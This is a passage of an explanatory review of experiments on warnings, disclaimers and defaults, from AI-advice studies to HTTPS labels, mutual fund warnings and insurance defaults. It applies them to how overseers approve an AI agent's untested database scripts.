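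The comparison isn't fair as it stands, because the characters that didn't admit to having no data nearly always made up a plausible answer as well. But some characters did both, giving a plausible answer and also mentioning that the survey didn't cover the question. Kaate and colleagues don't report how well users did in each combination, but it can be worked out from their counts:

| The character's reply | Users | Answered correctly |
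|---|---|---|
| Admitted having no data | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| Admitted it, but also made up an answer | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Only made up an answer | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Did neither | 1 | 1 |

Among users who got a made-up answer, the admission tripled the share who answered correctly. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The admissions also weren't randomly assigned to characters, so the replies may have differed in other ways. Still, this is the best available sign that explicitly stating an absence can help people.

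The second row also supports the earlier advice to keep unchecked claims out of the notice, since an admission seems to help people less when it comes with a plausible answer. Users also complained about long replies, and one said a sentence and a half about the missing data would have been enough.

Other research confirms that people rely less on answers that express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could use a model's answer to a trivia question or look up the answer themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people take a statement with no words of doubt as a confident one, much as Hu's models did with bare claims.

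The trivia figures show that doubtful wording makes people cautious, but they can't show whether it makes them more accurate because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Disclaimers on good and bad advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in jars shown in two photographs. People answered each question themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that people saw both good and bad recommendations.

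A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. Another quarter saw a reminder to verify it because "I may not have complete information about your context". For the rest, the advice either had its less certain words highlighted or only implied the answer, so that people had to work it out. When someone's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, these were the chances of switching to it:

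| Advice on the logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The last column is analogous to the approval gap. The disclaimer improved it most, by making people follow bad advice less often and good advice slightly more often. Highlighting and implied answers also reduced reliance on bad advice, but they reduced reliance on good advice too.

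The disclaimer worked less well on the jar task. If reliance means moving more than halfway towards the advice, the disclaimer reduced reliance on good advice from 80% to 74% and on bad advice from 61% to 53%, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Across both tasks, Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of how well people distinguished good advice from bad. Only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was statistically significant, and one such result in 12 could easily be luck.

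This disclaimer resembled a no-guarantee notice that appears on every request regardless of the facts. People couldn't use it to identify bad advice, so it could only prompt them to think harder. That helps with a logic puzzle, because everything needed to solve it is on the page. But a manager who thinks harder about a one-line request still won't know whether a backup exists.

General warnings have often had no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, randomly assigned 186 medical students to see either this warning or no warning beside advice that disagreed with their diagnosis. The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They rarely took the advice even without the warning, which left little room for it to make them more sceptical.

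A larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), also found no effect on behaviour. It analysed data from 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. Labels above the chat changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a small effect, so this is stronger evidence that the labels do not change behaviour than a similar result from a few dozen people would be.

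Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a particular AI system tends to fail looks more promising, although there is less evidence for it. In one study they cite, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", the notice "Not tested on a copy" is specific in this sense, and it also suggests what to do next.

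Making a notice specific isn't enough, however. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of an AI's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertain relations made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's own account of its uncertainty. An overseer might similarly assume that the harness has already found every weak point, and check only what the notices cover.

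Evidence that people can inspect seems to work better than explanations. Blanchard and colleagues report that in an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In a smaller study for the same paper, people's confidence rose and fell as they looked more closely at ChatGPT's answers, but they changed their own answer in only 3 of 47 cases. A no-guarantee notice could likewise make an overseer uneasy without changing the decision.

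### The missing experiment

A direct experiment could ask overseers to approve or reject requests to run database scripts, half of them safe and half harmful. One group would see no line about testing, another would see "Not tested on a copy", and a third would see "Ran on yesterday's copy; log attached". The requests would otherwise be identical across groups. Each would have to show enough of the script for a careful reader to recognize a harmful one, because otherwise no wording could lead overseers to approve safe scripts more often than harmful ones.

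Each person should see only one version. If the same person saw notices on only some requests, the notices might make the other requests look safer, just as the "FALSE" stamps made unstamped headlines seem more accurate.

Comparing notice with silence would then show whether the notice made people warier of every script, better at spotting the harmful ones, or neither.

A fourth group could see the words "Tested on a copy" followed by an empty space. If this group did as well as the group that saw the notice, the main problem with saying nothing would be that people overlook the omission. If it did no better than the group that saw nothing, drawing attention to the omission wouldn't be enough.

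This design is artificial in that safe and harmful scripts carry the notice equally often, so the notice gives no information about which are harmful. In practice, untested scripts should fail more often than tested ones, and a good overseer would take that into account. A second experiment should therefore make every statement true and let untested scripts be harmful more often than tested ones, as in the invented example of 1,000 scripts. It would compare requests that never mention testing with requests that always carry either the guarantee or the notice.

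Both experiments should offer a third button, "Run the test first", alongside "approve" and "refuse". Without it, researchers would have to count a sensible request for more evidence as a refusal. They should also record whether people open the test log, since Blanchard and colleagues found that most studies measure only whether people relied on the AI, not whether they doubted or checked it. Hossain and colleagues propose showing some deliberately wrong summaries to see whether people catch them, and these experiments could include a few false guarantees for the same reason.

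The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the notice lowers unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, the same fall as between the log and the consequence view. A standard formula gives the number of decisions about harmful scripts in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.219 + 0.183) ÷ 0.083² ≈ 460

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Hossain and colleagues had 120 such decisions per interface, enough to reliably detect a fall of about 15 percentage points but not one of 8.

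The formula assumes that every decision is independent. But a trusting person tends to approve one request after another, so six decisions by one person provide less information than single decisions by six people. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With six harmful scripts per person:

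| Similarity of one person's decisions (ρ) | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 154 |
| 0.3 | 1,150 | 192 |

Even the top row needs nearly four times as many people per group as the 20 in the invoice study.

Detecting a change in the approval gap takes more data, because the gap combines two uncertain rates. For a change from 55.0 to 61.7 points, each group would need about 1,120 decisions on harmful scripts and the same number on safe ones, even if all the decisions were independent. If notices had as large an effect as the admissions in the study of simulated characters, which raised correct answers from 21% to 64%, about 17 decisions per group would be enough.

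An experiment in a real company would be harder still. If one script in 100 were harmful, each group would have to review about 46,000 requests to produce 460 decisions on harmful scripts. Researchers would probably have to plant harmful-looking scripts among the real requests and make sure none could reach the live database.

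## Do labels that announce a missing protection change behaviour?

Browser makers and financial regulators have for about twenty years labelled things that lack a protection, such as unencrypted web pages and investments not covered by a compensation scheme. Some of these labels have been tested in large experiments, which provide better evidence than any yet available on approval requests.

A label can fail at four points. People may not notice it, may not understand it, may understand it without seeing more risk, or may see more risk and go ahead anyway. Most studies measure only one or two of these failures. Many also compare a new label with an old one, which helps a regulator choose between wordings but doesn't show whether either works better than no label.

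### The padlock that nobody missed

Sites whose addresses begin with "https" encrypt their traffic, which stops anyone between the browser and the site from reading or altering it. Older "http" pages lack this protection. Browsers used to show a padlock on https pages and nothing on http pages, so they did not warn users when the protection was missing.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, observed what people did when the browser padlock disappeared. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, mostly Harvard students, and had them log in several times to look up harmless details, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even. Twenty-eight participants used their own accounts, and 39 played the role of a doctor with a test account. A program on the laptop made each login look less safe than the one before, although the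 connection was secure throughout.

| What people saw when logging in | Entered the password (everyone) | Entered the password (own account) |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock and no "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| The customer's chosen security picture missing as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page security warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

(The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.)

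None of the 63 people held back when the padlock was missing, so the true share who would is probably below 5%. Three mentioned the padlock or "https" afterwards, but only while explaining their reaction to a later clue.

The missing picture is a more awkward case for anyone designing notices, because customers were told it was missing. The bank had repeatedly warned them not to log in without their picture. The researchers replaced it with a message saying that the bank was upgrading the feature and that customers should call if it didn't return within 24 hours. Nearly everyone accepted this explanation. An agent that could write its own explanation for a missing test might be just as persuasive, which is a good argument for the schema's fixed list of reasons.

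About half of the participants stopped when the full-page warning appeared. It mentioned a possible attack and recommended closing the site, so it did much more than announce a missing protection. Everyone also saw the three clues in the same order, and the earlier ones may have made people suspicious by the end. Schechter and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the clues. Their study is strong evidence that people overlook a missing padlock, but it can't show how much a simple notice would have helped.

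Role-players who were told that their character was worried about password security were no more cautious than the others. After the full-page warning, 12 of 17 still entered the password, compared with 10 of 18 who had no such instruction. One participant went ahead after the warning because the security picture had reappeared, and the bank had taught its customers that the picture meant they were safe. In an approval request, "Full backup taken" might similarly lead a hurried overseer to disregard "Not tested on a copy".

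### Chrome stops marking the safe pages

Google (2016) cited studies showing that users don't take a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and announced that its Chrome browser would label http pages as "Not secure". Google introduced the labels gradually, partly because people stop noticing warnings that appear too often. From January 2017, Chrome labelled http pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and by July 2018 it labelled all http pages. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* explained that Chrome would also drop the word "Secure" from https pages, so that eventually only insecure pages would be marked.

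This reversed the meaning of an unmarked page, from having no known protection to having passed a check. That is reasonable in a browser, because the browser checks every connection and adds the label automatically. It would be dangerous in a system where an agent has to remember to write the label.

HTTPS became more common while Chrome was adding the labels. AlternativeTo's *Google Chrome now labels non-HTTPS sites as not secure* reports that by July 2018, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37, and the protected share of Chrome's traffic on Android phones had risen from 42% to 76%.

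But sites were already switching before any label appeared. In the seven months or so before the 2016 announcement, 12 of the top 100 sites moved to https, or about 1.7 a month. The rise from 37 to 83 took about 22 months, an average of 2.1 a month. Encryption also became cheaper and easier during this period, and Google offered site owners free and automatic versions. The labels may have helped, but these figures don't isolate their effect from other causes.

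Much of any effect the label had probably came through site owners, who didn't want customers to see "Not secure" beside their name. A visitor who never reads the label still benefits if the owner adds encryption to remove it. We therefore can't tell from the adoption figures whether visitors became more careful on the pages that remained insecure.

Adoption then levelled off. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that https has accounted for 95 to 99% of page visits in Chrome since about 2020. Google chose a stronger measure than a label for the rest. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without https. The user can choose to "go back" or "continue to site", according to Decipher's *Google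 Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). Users will therefore see the notice when they decide whether to visit the site, instead of at the edge of the screen. Google's choice suggests that it no longer expected the label to move the remaining visits to https, but it isn't evidence that the new prompt will.

### "Does not guarantee future results"

Mutual funds pool many people's money to buy shares and other investments, and American funds often advertise their past returns. High past returns are mostly luck, so they are a poor guide to the future. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires these advertisements to carry a warning, usually worded "Past performance does not guarantee future results", which is almost exactly a no-guarantee notice. *Mutual Fund Advertising* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that the warning must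 by law be close to the performance figures and in type at least as large as most of the text.

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, compared this warning with no warning. People who saw the warning were no less willing to invest in the advertised fund and expected no lower returns from it. A blunter warning worked much better. It stated that people should not expect the advertised performance to continue and that strong past performance "is often a matter of chance" (quoted in Newall and Parker, *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*).

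The study tested more than 500 students, and even the blunt warning didn't stop all of them from chasing past returns, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. The researchers acknowledged that their experiment probably overstated the effect of warnings, because students in an experiment read an advertisement more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

*Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) examines when the standard warning fails. In the first experiment, 167 people compared two invented funds with the same average return. One had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other had gone up and down. About half the participants saw the warning under both advertisements.

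Of the people who saw the label, 81% later picked it out of a list of statements, compared with 7% of those who hadn't seen it. People also believed it, rating their agreement at an average of 7.5 on a nine-point scale. Yet the label had no detectable effect on which fund they preferred, and they liked the rising fund more the longer it had risen steadily.

The problem was how people interpreted the disclaimer. They agreed most that it meant past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" (7.0 out of 9), and tended to disagree that it meant past performance is completely irrelevant (4.3). This reading is reasonable, because very little guarantees future results. People can accept that past returns don't guarantee them and still believe that past returns make them likely.

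An overseer could therefore easily take a notice such as "No guarantee that this can be undone" to mean that the change can probably be undone, but nobody will promise it. If the harness has found no backup, "No backup exists" is harder to misread.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 83 people in each group and answers this spread out, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more on the nine-point scale. But Mercer and colleagues found the same in their larger experiment.

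In their second experiment, Johnson and colleagues tried to make the warning more effective. They showed 120 people a single fund with one of three warnings, placed either above or below the rest of the advertisement. The first was the standard text, and the second was a longer version the SEC had proposed. The third said that, according to scientific research, mutual funds can't do better than luck, and concluded that "their past performance is irrelevant". Only the third warning made people less willing to buy.

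Moving the warning to the top made no difference to willingness to buy, and people were less likely to remember the standard text there (48%) than at the bottom (71%). How well people remembered a warning was a poor guide to whether it influenced them. About 81% of people who saw the standard warning recognised it later, compared with 61% for the strong warning, but only the strong one worked.

The result is statistically borderline, and the strong warning differed from the others in several ways. It cited a source and stated a fact about the funds instead of denying a promise. The experiment also had no group without a warning. Still, the result is consistent with Mercer and colleagues' finding that blunter wording works better.

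### Telling people what to do instead

A warning can also point towards a better choice. Newall and Parker asked 1,003 people to choose one of four funds with similar strategies. The sensible choice was therefore the fund with the lowest fees, but the researchers had given the fund with the highest fees the best past returns. Each participant saw one of four warnings.

| Message of the warning | Chose the cheapest fund | Chose the fund with the best past returns |
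|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results | 12.3% | 43.1% |
| Fees are a permanent loss of wealth | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 17.9% | 32.7% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 20.7% | 28.4% |

The warning in the bottom row worked best, and the one about permanent losses was not significantly better than the standard text. Everyone saw a warning, so all four comparisons are between labels. Even with the most effective wording, almost four in five people did not choose the cheapest fund, although it would have earned them the largest bonus (only ten cents).

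For the database script, the equivalent would be a notice that also offers a remedy, such as "Not tested on a copy. Run the test first?" The overseer then has an option besides approving the risk or abandoning the job.

Palmiter and Taha, two of the researchers behind the 2010 experiment, argue in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (2012) that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning and should seriously consider banning performance advertisements altogether. Taha told the reporter that a good warning is one that makes people ignore the figures. If so, it is hard to see why funds should be allowed to print them.

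The same argument supports keeping an agent's unchecked claim of authorisation out of the notice, as Hu's results also suggested. The case for banning fund advertising is less clear. GAO found mixed evidence of harm to investors, and estimated that only 9% of the advertisements it sampled emphasised performance.

A warning can also make people trust a statement less without changing how they use it. Hedge Fund Alpha describes an experiment in which people read a drinks company's press release either with or without a 120-word caution against relying on its forecasts. Those who saw the caution rated the information as less reliable (4.86 against 5.36 out of 7), but both groups lowered their estimates of the company's value by about the same amount.

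### "Unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong"

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested labels that spell out the consequences of risky investments. British advertisements for these investments often carried the brief but rather abstract warning "Capital at risk". In *Choosing wisely*, Feddersen, Gilchrist and colleagues (2020) compared this warning with "You could lose all of your money invested in this product", followed by a statement that the investment was much riskier than a savings account. People judged the risks more accurately with the new label. Their choices changed less, although they became slightly less likely to prefer cryptoassets or mini-bonds (risky loans to companies) to a safe savings account.

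A larger experiment came closer to testing a no-guarantee notice. Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Going beyond 'capital at risk'*, showed 14,250 people two mock web pages, one advertising shares and the other advertising either crowdfunding or cryptoassets. The shares page always carried the old label, "Your capital is at risk", in small type. The other page carried the old label in small type, the old label in large type on a red background, or one of several new labels.

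Every new label carried a warning that people could lose all their money and were "unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong", with a link to a two-minute explanation. Some versions added a sentence, for example that it was all right to be scared or that few British adults held the investment.

Participants then answered questions about the risks and advised an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 towards a deposit on a house. With the new labels, the share of questions they answered correctly rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. The results for cryptoassets show how the effect weakened on the way from belief to action:

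| Measure | Old label, small type | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rated cryptoassets at least 8 out of 10 for risk | 71% | 84–88% |
| Would recommend them to the friend | About 70% | 7 to 10 points lower |
| Average amount recommended | £1,608 | £1,086–£1,185 |

Most people came to regard cryptoassets as highly risky, but most still advised the friend to buy some. They recommended about a third less money, which is arguably a sensible response to a risk. An overseer can't compromise in this way if the only choices are to approve or refuse the whole database merge, although an agent could offer to merge ten records first.

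About a third of those who saw the small labels thought that neither page had a warning, so some people were certainly missing them. But printing the old label larger and in red was not enough to change what people recommended. For cryptoassets, it also improved neither their understanding nor their sense of the risk. For crowdfunding, it improved both, but less than the new labels did.

Information behind the link reached people less reliably than information on the label. Only 48% of people opened the link. Those who didn't still did better than the comparison group on two questions that the label answered, but not consistently better on three whose answers were in the linked explanation. People who skip links may differ from those who open them, so this isn't a clean test. Still, it suggests putting "Nobody has run a test" in the request itself and leaving only the details for the link.

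The experiment has two limits as evidence for no-guarantee notices. Every participant saw a label, so the experiment did not test whether having a label is better than having none. Every new label also mentioned both the missing protection and the possibility of losing everything, so it is unclear how much the missing protection itself mattered.

A more striking label on one investment could also make people less likely to rate another as risky. In the crowdfunding group, 59% of people who saw only old labels rated the risk of shares at least 6 out of 10. When crowdfunding had a more striking label, this fell to as little as 46%, although the label on shares hadn't changed. Many people then reported that only crowdfunding had a warning, and seemed to have missed the label on shares.

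Shares are safer than cryptoassets, so some of this effect may reflect a reasonable comparison. Delias and colleagues also point out that an earlier FCA study found no such effect, and that showing just two products may have exaggerated the contrast. In approval requests, a prominent notice about testing could make an overseer overlook a less prominent one about the backup. Giving all four guarantees the same type size and layout would be an easy precaution.

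The FCA also tested information that interrupted people on the way to investing. According to a summary by Delias and colleagues, short questions and answers at these "decision points" improved people's understanding and made them less likely to recommend the investment. In a separate test, decision points reduced the number of people who certified themselves as eligible to buy high-risk investments. The interruptions also gave people new information, so their timing may not fully explain these effects.

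### Supplements, preprints and connected devices

Evidence from other fields is thinner, but it includes some of the closest matches to a no-guarantee notice. Since the 1990s, American dietary supplements that make certain health claims have had to carry the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration". Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that such disclaimers don't reliably communicate their intended message. One likely reason is that the sentence mentions an agency and a procedure but not the consequence. Shoppers have to know that the agency doesn't approve supplements before sale, and then infer that the pill may do nothing.

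Scientific preprints are papers that researchers publish before other experts have reviewed them. In *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle tested how credible non-scientists in Germany and the United States find them. Without an explanation, people found results from preprints as credible as results from reviewed articles. After a short explanation of peer review and the fact that preprints haven't been through it, they found the preprints less credible. The experiments did not compare preprints with papers whose review status was unstated, and they measured whether people believed the findings but not what they did with them.

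So an unfamiliar label is little better than no label, but a sentence or two of explanation can fix this. "Not tested on a copy" should need less explanation than "preprint", at least for someone who works with databases. A manager who doesn't work with them may need to be told that a test on a copy would have shown which customers the script merges.

For connected devices such as cameras and thermostats, the protection is a promise of security updates. In *Security Update Labels* (2020), Philipp Morgner and colleagues proposed a compulsory label that gives the date until which the maker guarantees updates, or states that there is no guarantee. A harness would likewise have to state when a guarantee is missing. They asked more than 1,400 people to choose between products that differed in their labels and other features. How long updates were guaranteed accounted for 8% to 35% of the influence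 on people's choices, and mattered most for products that people already considered a security risk.

Those percentages measure how far choices moved across the whole range of labels. They don't isolate the effect of replacing silence with "no guarantee", which is the change a rule against silence would make. The choices were also hypothetical, and a shopper in a real store might never look at the label. But participants did give real weight to a guarantee when they could see that one product had it and another didn't.

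### Features of the labels that worked

Reviews that pool many kinds of warning support treating the steps separately. Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main, in *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (2004), analysed attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance separately, and found that features such as vividness and location influenced only some of them. A label that is easy to see can therefore succeed on one outcome but fail on another. Feddersen and colleagues also cite a 2019 review in which the Dutch and Australian financial regulators concluded that disclosures often have no effect on behaviour. In one Dutch case, the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" did not change what people thought about loans or what they did, at least in the short term, presumably because they already knew this.

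The evidence best supports labels that state a plain consequence. Blunter wording worked better than the standard warning in both sets of American experiments, and the FCA's new labels did better than "Your capital is at risk" on understanding, belief and recommendations. Wording that mentions a better alternative helped in Newall and Parker's test. The evidence for putting the notice at the moment of decision is weaker, because the browser warning and the FCA's decision points changed the timing and also added information. None of these studies varied one feature at a time against a page with no label.

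Most of these studies also measure whether people become more cautious, not whether they choose better. A health warning on cigarettes succeeds if people smoke less. Feddersen and colleagues note that investment warnings have the subtler purpose of helping people choose products that suit them. A no-guarantee notice has the same purpose. Reporting only that people recommended cryptoassets less is like reporting a fall in the unsafe approval rate without giving the legitimate approval rate.

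Even so, the investment experiments give a good reason to revise the notices for the customer database. Here is how they might read if the harness's records support each statement:

| Vague notice | Plainer notice |
|---|---|
| "Not guaranteed to have been tested" | "Nobody has tested this script. It may merge the wrong customers." |
| "No guarantee that this can be undone" | "No backup exists. You can't restore customers merged by mistake." |
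| "Task limits may apply" | "Nobody has checked whether this changes records you didn't ask about." |
| "Authorisation subject to confirmation" | "The database owner has not confirmed this change." |

The plainer notices are also easier to get wrong. If the harness has failed to find a backup, "No backup exists" could still be false, whereas "No backup found" is accurate.

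## Does it matter whether a protection is given up by signing or by default?

Overseers can skim past even a plainly worded notice, so a system can require them to accept the lack of a protection in a separate step, such as ticking "Run without a backup". This is an explicit waiver, because the overseer gives up the protection by a visible act. In an implicit waiver, the default leaves the protection out, and the overseer loses it by doing nothing. Most approval requests work this way. For example, a manager who approves a one-line request to merge customer records also accepts an untested script, though nothing on the screen mentions testing.

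Defaults often change what people end up with. There is much less evidence that signing something helps people understand what they are giving up.

### Why people keep the default

Suppose the harness can test every script on a copy, but only if the manager switches this on. The manager might leave it off just because changing a setting takes effort. The default may also look like a recommendation, since whoever built the harness presumably had a reason for it. People also tend to judge options as gains or losses relative to their starting point, and to give losses more weight. A manager would therefore tend to see a test as ten minutes lost if testing is off by default, but see skipping it as losing a safeguard if testing is on by default.

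*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-in default, where people get something only if they ask for it, with an opt-out default, where they get it unless they decline. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

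The results varied widely. Opt-out clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets and clearly lowered it in two. In the other ten, the difference could have been due to chance. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation, so the average effect is a poor forecast for a new setting such as approval requests.

To find out why the effects differed, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design involved each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies made opting out difficult, whereas real systems sometimes do. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

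Journals may also prefer large effects to small ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found, if anything, the opposite: their correction raised the estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues applied a different correction to a much broader collection of experiments on "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04, and the evidence for the group of nudges that includes defaults became inconclusive. That group also includes other techniques, so the result doesn't directly correct the 0.68 estimate. But *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) also describes recent default effects as smaller and less consistent than early ones. It would be unwise to expect 27 points from changing a default in an approval request.

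### The right to sue in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

Car insurance provides a well-known example of an implicit waiver. New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper policy with a limited right. Drivers with the limited right could still recover costs such as medical bills, but could sue for pain and suffering only if the injury was serious. The limited right was the default in New Jersey, while the full right was the default in Pennsylvania.

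Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, supported their experiments on hypothetical choices with examples from real insurance markets. One example compared New Jersey, where drivers had a limited right to sue by default, with Pennsylvania, where they had the full right by default. Howard Kunreuther, one of the researchers, later summarised it with Mark Pauly in *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* (2020). They report that 80% of New Jersey drivers and 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept the default, so about 20% of drivers had the full right to sue in New Jersey, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania.

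The two states probably differed in other ways, such as insurance prices, so the default may not explain the whole gap. A change within New Jersey is a somewhat better comparison. Herbers (1994), in *Choice No-Fault*, explains that drivers there used to choose whether they could sue once their medical bills passed $200 or only once they passed $1,500. The default was $200, which in practice gave drivers almost a full right to sue, and about 80% of them had it. In 1989, the state made a limited right the default, and 80 to 90% of drivers then had that. Most of them probably had not changed their minds about lawsuits. However, the state also replaced the dollar amounts with a definition of serious injury, so the options changed along with the default.

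These percentages include drivers who never replied, so they don't show how many people made a decision. Yet Claims Journal's *NAMIC* (2005) later reported that about 92% of New Jersey drivers "have chosen" the limited right, and quoted an insurers' association that said they had done so to save money. The limited right was the default, and still is, according to a summary by the law firm MWL. Some drivers surely did want the lower premium, but the 92% figure doesn't show how many.

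An approval log that records "approved without a test" could mislead in the same way. A later reader may conclude that the manager weighed the risk and accepted it, when the manager never thought about testing. The log should therefore record whether the request mentioned the missing test and whether the manager had to respond to it.

Kunreuther and Pauly point out that it is also unclear which default served drivers better. They also ran an experiment that randomly assigned 811 people a default health insurance plan with either a low or a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does). Anyone could switch. At one set of prices, 55% chose the low deductible when it was the default and 41% when it wasn't; at another, 50% and 40% did. Everyone then chose again with the other plan as the default. Over the two rounds, 23% took the default both times, but 19% rejected it both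 times.

The default therefore mattered much less here than the insurance figures might suggest. One possible reason is that everyone saw the exact risk and prices and had to choose, whereas a real driver could leave the form unanswered.

### Making everyone answer

A system can also require an answer instead of setting a default. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that stopped requiring one. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the company's retirement savings plan. After that, they received a phone number to call if they wanted to join. Three months after starting work, 69% of those who got the form had joined, compared with 41% of those who got the phone number.

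Many of the others eventually joined, and the gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. So the form mostly stopped people from putting the decision off. Having to decide quickly doesn't seem to have made them careless, because they chose savings rates similar to those their colleagues reached after thirty months. A manager who approves a database script can't catch up like this, because once the script has merged the wrong customers, it is too late to test it.

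This wasn't a designed experiment, and the company switched from paper to telephone at the same time. It also made the plan more attractive, which should have raised enrolment among the later employees and narrowed the gap. Under the old system, employees who missed the deadline had to wait until January, but that wait can't explain a gap that lasted for years.

White describes an organ donation experiment that had a similar result. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose with no default. The opt-in default therefore seems to have excluded many people who would have agreed if asked.

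Even a required choice needs a rule for people who don't answer. The financial company treated a missing form as a decision not to join, but didn't publicise this. Only 5% of employees failed to return the form, probably because it came with other legally required papers and the company sent reminders. *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults, and the Incentive to Choose* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2021) describes a prescription plan where 42% of employees chose home delivery, 39% chose pharmacy pick-up, and 19% made no choice and lost their insurance subsidy. For a destructive database script, the sensible rule is that the script doesn't run if no one answers.

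In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, required choice works best when people need different things and tend to put off deciding, but a well-chosen default is better when people understand the subject poorly. This is a reason not to ask a manager with no technical background whether to skip a test. The harness should run the test by default and leave the decision to skip it to somebody who knows what might go wrong.

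### Choices that state what is lost

A required choice can also state what a person would give up by refusing. Keller, Harlam and colleagues (2011), in *Enhanced active choice*, asked 55 employees of an educational institution to imagine that their employer recommended a flu shot and offered a possible $50 saving on health insurance. One group could tick a box if they would get the shot. Another had to choose between "I will" and "I will not". In the third group, anyone refusing had to choose a statement that they wouldn't get the shot "even if it means I may increase my risk" and didn't want to save $50.

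A second study asked 110 employees whether they wanted a reminder to get a flu shot. The pointed alternative to "I want a reminder" was "I want to remind myself".

| Format | Would get the shot | Wanted a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Tick to accept | 42% | 45% |
| Tick to decline | Not tested | 52% |
| Plain required choice | 62% | 52% |
| Pointed required choice | 75% | 93% |

In the first study, the difference between the plain and pointed wording could easily be due to chance. In the second, the difference was large, but the pointed wording described a chore rather than a loss. The default also made little difference in the second study, since 45% and 52% are too close to tell apart in a group this small.

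Two field trials offered automatic refills to more than 21,000 customers of a company that manages prescriptions. Those who didn't enrol had to order each refill themselves. Compared with an ordinary opt-in, a required choice with pointed wording raised enrolment from 15.7% to 32% in recorded phone calls and from 12.3% to 21.9% on the website. The trials can't separate the effect of the wording from that of having to answer, because both differed from the opt-in. Website customers given the required choice couldn't leave the page without answering, and 15.2% of those who enrolled this way later left the programme, compared with 10.2% of those who had opted in. Some may have agreed mainly to get past the page.

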